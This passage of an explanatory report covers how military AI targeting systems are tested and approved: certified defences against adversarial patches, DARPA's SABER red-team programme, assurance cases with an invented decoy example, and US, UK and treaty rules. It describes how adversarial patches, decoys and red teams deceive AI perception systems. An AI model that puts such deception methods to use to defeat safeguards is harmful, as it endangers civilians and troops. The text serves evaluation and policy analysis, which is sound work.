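Another approach is to guarantee a warning instead of the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which does this for 82.0 percent of ImageNet pictures, almost every picture the model labels correctly. But it raises false alarms on 48.6 percent of the clean pictures that the model labels correctly, compared with 16.0 percent for a simpler detector. With HiCert, a targeting system that referred every warning to an analyst would send almost half of its correct answers for review. In an actual attack, HiCert caught every harmful version of 94 percent of the pictures, compared with 67 percent for the simpler detector.

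Most of these certificates describe clean test pictures, but a picture taken by a drone in combat may already contain a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed that earlier masking methods can't certify such a picture once the patch has changed the model's answer. Their own method certified 35.1 percent of these pictures with a patch covering about 0.5 percent of the image, and 24.8 percent with one covering 2 percent. But its certified accuracy on clean pictures was lower, at 39.5 percent against the larger patch, compared with 53.4 percent for PatchCURE, an efficient successor to PatchCleanser. Neither PatchCURE nor a leading rival method could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each about 5 percent of the image.

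A certified defence may also work badly on a new task. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 percent of the signs with one ordinarily trained classifier and 4.8 percent with another. Masks over the centre hid the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 looked the same. After the classifiers were trained on masked pictures, PatchCleanser certified 53.5 and 60.0 percent of the signs.

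The problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy. The better classifier correctly identified 99.2 percent of the unaltered signs and 76.6 percent of those with a patch designed to fool it. Adding PatchCleanser without retraining lowered the second figure to 74.6 percent, and retraining raised it to 85.7 percent. The attacks did not target the defence, so an enemy who did target it might succeed more often, but the 60.0 percent figure holds against any patch of the permitted size. Launchers and tankers could pose a similar problem if the feature that distinguishes them is small enough for a mask to hide.

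| Method | Pictures | Patch size | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 2022 | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, 2025 | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5%, with the doubt above |
| HiCert, 2025 | ImageNet | 2% | 82.5%, before warnings | 82.0%, for a warning only |
| MRCert, 2026 | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser with mask training, 2026 | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

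No comparable results for military vehicles seem to be public. These methods also label a single object, while a drone first has to find objects in a wide scene. Xiang and colleagues addressed part of that problem in 2023 with ObjectSeeker, which certifies that a patch can't hide an object from a detector.

The permitted patches are also small. If a lorry measuring 10 by 2.5 metres exactly fills a picture taken from above, a 2 percent patch is a square about 70 centimetres wide. A guarantee against such a patch is useful against a sticker but doesn't cover stripes that run the length of the lorry.

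### From GARD to SABER

In 2019, DARPA announced an earlier programme on such defences, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). GARD aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and realistic ways to test them. Its most lasting products are probably its public testing tools, which include Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. DARPA planned to finish GARD in 2024.

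GARD mainly tested models, while SABER is meant to test whole vehicles in battlefield-like conditions. In most earlier demonstrations, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers had access to the model's inner workings, which an enemy may not have. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had focused too much on the model, when sensors and data links can also be vulnerable.

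The programme relies on a *red team*, a group with permission to imitate an enemy's attacks so that the defenders can learn from them. Its hypothesis, according to Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, is that a red team that combines physical deception, attacks on AI, cyber operations and electronic warfare will assess a system better than a team without these techniques. It plans to test two kinds of system:

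| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Example sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
| Main measure | Average speed without a human driver | Share of missions completed |

The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on the ground vehicle and nine on the drone, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9 of each period. The last two months are for writing up the lessons. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the next three should raise the red team's effectiveness 10, 20 and 40 percent above it. The formula for effectiveness is:

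effectiveness = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money the red team needed, each converted to a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. A vehicle that averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack has a P of 0.6. If T and C are also 0.6 and the weights are equal, effectiveness is 1.67. If the red team later halves its time and cost, effectiveness rises to 2.5 even though the vehicle still averages 12 km/h under attack.

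That 50 percent improvement would pass the final target without revealing any new weakness in the vehicle. It would still be worth knowing, because an enemy also prefers cheap and quick attacks. But a commander deciding whether to use the vehicle needs P, T and C separately, and the conditions in which the team measured them. (For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission *failure* rate as the performance under attack. Taken literally, that would lower the red team's score whenever it caused more failures, so DARPA presumably means the success rate.)

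Varying how much the red team knows is one of the most useful parts of the plan. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. RAND judged many hidden-object attacks infeasible partly because the attacker would need to know too much. If the red team does nearly as well with little access, that reason will no longer hold. The team must also deal with several sensors at once and will experiment with how easily defenders notice an attack.

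SABER leaves out language models, so its results won't show whether planted text could mislead the software that writes a commander's briefing. It also doesn't develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the people who run the systems.

No results from SABER's exercises appear to be public as of early December 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop software for the programme and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began around then, the first ground-vehicle experiment was due in about October. DARPA said it wanted to assess systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, so some may enter service before the programme ends.

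### What each kind of test can reveal

No single method can provide many trials, realistic conditions and a determined enemy at once.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory benchmark | Exact comparisons between models, rare errors, certified accuracy | Any deception that isn't in the data, and faults in the rest of the system |
| Simulation | Thousands of combinations of weather, terrain and enemy behaviour | Effects that the programmers left out or modelled wrongly |
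| Field trial | Problems with real sensors, dust, radio links and tired operators | Rare failures and, if nobody plays the enemy, deliberate deception |
| Red-team exercise | Weaknesses that a thinking opponent can find and combine | Anything beyond the team's skill, time or knowledge of the enemy |

Woo and Lee's patch experiment showed that simulated results need to be checked outdoors. Field trials are otherwise realistic but often have no enemy. DARPA tested an off-road driving system at Fort Irwin, California, in the eighth and last experiment of its RACER programme. The US Air Force's two-week DASH exercise in Las Vegas measured the workload of officers who used AI for battle management. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions no attempt to deceive the software. Such an exercise can show whether AI helps a crew work faster, but not whether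 the crew would notice if someone fed the AI false tracks.

Realistic tests also provide few trials. DARPA expects each SABER experiment to last at least seven days. If a vehicle made ten independent runs a day over seven days without failing, the 3/n rule would show only that its failure rate was below about 4 percent. The rule doesn't strictly apply to a red-team exercise, because the team changes its methods after each run. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may reflect a weak team rather than a strong system.

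To check the team's skill, an army could have someone outside the team plant known faults in the system before the exercise, a method software engineers have used since the 1970s. If the team finds 8 of the 10 planted faults and 4 real ones, there are probably about 5 real faults, so about one is still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones, which they may well be.

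Simulations and field tests work best together. Cheap simulations can suggest which deceptions to try in the field, and engineers can then reproduce each field failure in thousands of simulated variations. This would show whether the failure was a fluke or something an enemy could cause at will.

### Testing against secret tactics

A good red team needs to know how the enemy will try to deceive the system, but both sides keep this secret. The enemy hides new camouflage until it is needed. The army's own intelligence service hides what it has learned about that camouflage, because the enemy would change it if they found out. A red team without access to this intelligence may spend its time testing the system against outdated camouflage.

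SABER shows how hard it is to share knowledge of enemy deceptions and system weaknesses. Participants in its exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and techniques classified above that level are outside its scope. The most valuable intelligence about an enemy's deceptions may therefore never reach the red team. DARPA must also approve any publication in advance. This is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help an enemy, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests were hard enough.

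Developers shouldn't see all the test tactics. If they train a model on the same decoys the evaluators use, it may pass without getting better at recognising others. Evaluators can hold some decoys back for a final test and replace them afterwards, although this uses up material that may be hard to obtain.

Certified defences have an advantage here because their guarantees hold even if the enemy knows exactly how the defence works. An army could publish the method and the patch size it covers without weakening the proof. It would still have to keep secret which real deceptions the proof doesn't cover, and current methods leave out most of them.

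A test result can go out of date quickly, even if it is kept secret. Russian jamming made Excalibur shells largely ineffective within about six weeks, while SABER's experiments are two or three months apart. In wartime, evaluators would need to repeat the relevant tests whenever troops captured a new decoy or the system's errors suddenly increased.

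## Assurance cases and official approval

Before an army can use a weapon, someone has to decide that the test results are good enough. An *assurance case* supports that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use and environment. The best-known type is the safety case, which British engineers have long written for oil platforms, railways and military aircraft.

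Each *claim* in the case is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at least 90 percent of the vehicles this system nominates are launchers". The *evidence* is usually test results, design documents and field data, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. The argument relies on *assumptions* that the evidence doesn't establish, such as how many decoys the enemy owns.

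Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building assurance cases. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component in six stages: defining its role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system, including its operating environment, the hazardous situations it could meet and its behaviour outside the conditions its designers planned for. Both are general safety methods, so developers of a weapon have to add the enemy's actions to the analysis themselves.

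### A short case for a launcher detector

Suppose that software on a drone labels vehicles and nominates launchers to an analyst. A short assurance case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the case | Entry | York stage |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | At least 90 percent of nominated vehicles are launchers | SACE, safety requirements |
| Context | Northern sector, summer, daylight, below 3,000 metres | SACE, operating context |
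| Hazard | The model labels a tanker, bus or lorry as a launcher | SACE, hazardous scenarios |
| Requirements for the model | Finds at least 90 percent of launchers and flags at most 0.1 percent of other vehicles | AMLAS, safety requirements |
| Data | 40,000 pictures from the sector, 3,000 of them showing tankers | AMLAS, data management |
| Test evidence | A separate team's test, in which the model found 190 of 200 launchers and raised no false alarm in 3,000 independent sightings of other vehicles | AMLAS, model verification |
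| Deployment | The drone runs the tested version and abstains in snow, in darkness or above 3,000 metres | AMLAS, deployment; SACE, out-of-context operation |
| Assumption 1 | About 20 in 1,000 vehicles are launchers | SACE, operating context |
| Assumption 2 | The enemy has at most one decoy for every 20 launchers | SACE, operating context |

The argument connects the test results to the main claim. Among 1,000 vehicles, the model should find at least 18 of the 20 launchers and wrongly flag about one of the other 980. If there is also one decoy, and the model flags decoys as often as launchers, it adds 0.9 false nominations on average. Precision is then:

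18 ÷ (18 + 0.98 + 0.9) ≈ 0.91

The claim holds, though only just. Then the enemy puts out 40 plywood launchers, two for each real one, and the model flags 36 of them:

18 ÷ (18 + 0.98 + 36) ≈ 0.33

The software hasn't changed and every test result is still accurate, but two nominations in three are now wrong. Assumption 2 is false, so the main claim no longer has any support and the team has to reopen the case. The team can keep the check on the software version and the false-alarm rate for ordinary vehicles, but not the claim that the training data are adequate, because the data contain no plywood launchers.

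A thermal camera might repair the assurance case. If the camera confirms 95 percent of the launchers that the model flags, and removes none of the other false alarms, it has to reject more than 97 percent of the flagged decoys to restore precision to 90 percent. The team would need new tests to show that the camera can do this, and the case would need a new assumption that the enemy won't put heaters in the decoys. Until then, commanders should restrict the system or openly accept a weaker claim.

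A good case also attaches a trigger to the assumption, such as four decoys among 20 nominations, so that someone notices if it fails. If assumption 2 were true, four or more decoys would turn up in 20 nominations only about 1 percent of the time. If there were instead two decoys per launcher, the fourth would turn up after about six nominations on average. The trigger works only if analysts or damage assessors recognise the decoys, because otherwise the count stays low and the case still looks sound.

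### Looking for what is wrong with the case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that assurance cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and a developer who needs approval has an extra incentive to do so. Leveson thinks engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people aboard. The safety case was recent, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had also left about 40 percent of the hazards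 "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people preparing them to look for risks.

The team behind the launcher detector could make a similar mistake by citing the small number of decoys seen so far as evidence for assumption 2. That number leaves out any decoys good enough to go unnoticed.

Several remedies require engineers to look for reasons a claim might be false. In *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list these reasons and gain confidence in the claim only as they rule them out. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0*, they similarly record possible "defeaters" along with the answers. An obvious defeater here would be that the enemy is hiding most of its decoys. An independent reviewer can add others, and a red team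 like SABER's can try to demonstrate them.

These remedies seem sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how many accidents they prevent. They also depend on someone thinking of the right problem, and a list of 50 defeaters that omits the plywood launcher could even make the approving official more confident.

### Legal reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing a weapon that picks its own targets need to know how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones in the places where the army plans to use it. The article doesn't prescribe a review method or require states to publish the result. It covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and states can disagree about whether that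 includes decision-support software.

The United States is not a party to the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, adds technical requirements. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing.

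The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, so developers can't dismiss a failure because enemy deception caused it. It calls for unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still carries out its mission, but it sets no maximum failure rate and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that realistic tests included possible enemy actions, that someone will monitor changes in the environment and the data, and that engineers can reprogram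 the weapon quickly. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

Many systems never reach these officials. The senior review exempts weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The whole directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it presumably doesn't cover Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That argument is strong after Minab, where the error was in the target data and the missiles apparently flew where planners had sent them.

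The rules are ambiguous about cases like the invented plywood launchers. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures it is expected to face differ substantially from those in the earlier approval, but the wording doesn't clearly require one when the enemy has changed and the weapon hasn't. A separate clause requires the military to monitor whether changes in the operational environment call for more testing. An army that follows the directive should therefore retest the detector, but the three officials might not hear about it until engineers retrain the model.

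Outsiders can't tell how demanding the senior review is. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, no part of the department had triggered the full process between the directive's release in 2012 and its revision in 2023. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no agreed definition. The US mission to the UN defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

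### The missing update

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. As of early December, there appears to be no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence of whether it has done so, because the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

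In the memorandum, the White House calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that keep working outside their intended conditions. It requires an annual review of the directive and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Ten years passed between the directive's first version and its 2023 rewrite, so an annual review is an improvement, but an enemy can introduce a new decoy in a week.

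Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The letter also raises a less familiar danger, that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, hoping the host country would then restrict American bases or flights. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because the enemy would gain from the weapon's attack without protecting any target of its own.

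A September memo on drone defences shows how the Pentagon is speeding up approvals elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. But the value of the no-repeat rule depends on whether officials count a new enemy tactic as a material change.

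### Who must select the target

The April 2026 doctrine goes further than the directive in describing a future with less human control. According to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, it says the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Joint Staff said the revision came out of several years of exercises, war games and lessons learned, and pointed to its new material on reducing civilian harm. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

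It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's models on classified networks, but the two fell out because Anthropic maintained that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Campaigners want to require meaningful human control, which is stricter than "appropriate" judgement.

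The doctrine also suggests that AI may quickly corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, but a good decoy can deceive all of them.

Britain also does not require a person to select every target. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The ministry argues that a ship facing hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react.

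In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee called for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life and for an official definition of such weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon become outdated and hinder international talks. The ship example is convincing for missiles over open water, but it does little to justify letting software choose a parked vehicle in a town as a target. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which uses British policy permits.

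JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 rulebook on "dependable" AI, turns the 2022 policy into duties for project teams. They have to consider ethical risks alongside safety, security and law throughout a system's life. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees this work. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Britain must also carry out Article 36 reviews because it is a party to Additional Protocol I.

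### Fewer testers

Much of the directive depends on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

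A smaller central test office means fewer independent people to ask whether trials were hard enough, and such questioning is the main protection against confirmation bias. It doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, because the military services run most tests themselves. Meanwhile, the workload is growing. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, though the test office doesn't oversee all of them.

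The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill in Congress that would write the directive's review process into law and make the office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The same bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, which comes much closer to decision traceability than the directive does. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help reveal when an assumption was failing at several units at once, such as when each had found one or two decoys and considered them unimportant.

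None of this is law yet. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July to protest the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

### Systems that change after approval

An assurance case covers one version of a model. If the model learns from new data after fielding, the earlier test results come from a version that the army no longer uses.

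An update that improves average accuracy can still introduce new errors. Suppose the old model mislabels 50 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new one mislabels 40. The new model may have corrected 35 mistakes and made 25 new ones. If those 25 are all tankers, civilians could be in more danger than before.

Testing every update from scratch soon becomes impractical. If each test needs 3,000 independent sightings, as the launcher detector's did, weekly updates would require 156,000 sightings a year. Testers can reuse the same 3,000, but developers will gradually learn what passes, so the test will become easier even if no one intends it.

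Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram AI with new data, because a model that nobody can update will soon fall behind the enemy. It also requires appropriate testing of changes made after the initial operational tests, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The directive encourages automated tests and simulation for this, which can catch a known fault that has returned but are less likely to reveal a new one.

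American medical regulators can approve a plan in advance that specifies which changes a manufacturer may make to an AI device and how it must test them. An army could similarly approve retraining on new camouflage in advance but require a full review before adding a new type of target. The comparison is limited because medical devices don't face an enemy who studies them to find ways to deceive them.

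A weapon that keeps learning during a mission is much harder to approve. A hundred drones with different experiences would become a hundred different models, and a version number in the decision record would no longer identify which model made the decision. An enemy could also influence what the drones learned. If a drone treated each "launcher" it hit as a correct example, hitting plywood decoys would train it to attack more of them. York wrote AMLAS for models whose training finishes before deployment, and for now that seems a sensible condition for any weapon that selects its own targets.

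NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a vendor from silently replacing the language model behind a targeting tool. The government would still have to test the replacement before approving it.

### The Geneva talks

International rules might set a minimum standard for such tests, but states haven't agreed on any binding ones. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block them.

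In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons under the principles, because accountability can't be transferred to a machine. The principles also make risk assessment part of design, testing and deployment, but they include no test standard and aren't legally binding.

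In September 2026 the convention's expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but didn't settle its legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). It therefore remained unclear whether a government that fielded a badly tested weapon would be breaking a treaty or going against non-binding advice.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without settling this. Anews reported that the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

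About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, says they aimed to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability.

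The United States has long argued that existing law governs these weapons and that autonomy could reduce civilian harm by making attacks more precise. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Diplomats told InfoCom that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Activists blamed both countries for weakening the outcome, but they blamed Russia more.

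The American argument about precision is plausible for some weapons, but it depends on evidence that governments rarely publish. Existing law applies to every attack, but it doesn't specify how many trials a weapon must pass, whether those trials must include an adversary, or what records must survive a strike. A treaty could fill that gap, but one that required only "adequate" testing would leave much the same discretion as Directive 3000.09.

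The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for the most specific rules on predictability. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating and urged states to act on a UN resolution that 163 of them had supported the month before.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a definition that testers could apply. Nobody can predict every error of a machine-learning model, so a strict reading might ban nearly all weapons that use one to select targets. A looser reading would require a known error rate in stated conditions, which an assurance case can supply. But the launcher detector met that standard until the enemy built 40 decoys. A workable rule would probably also have to limit where and how long a weapon operates, and require users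 to stop using it when its assumptions fail.

Even a strong treaty would leave out much of the AI that armies use today. The Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a resulting treaty wouldn't cover a system like Maven, where a person approves each target nomination, however briefly.
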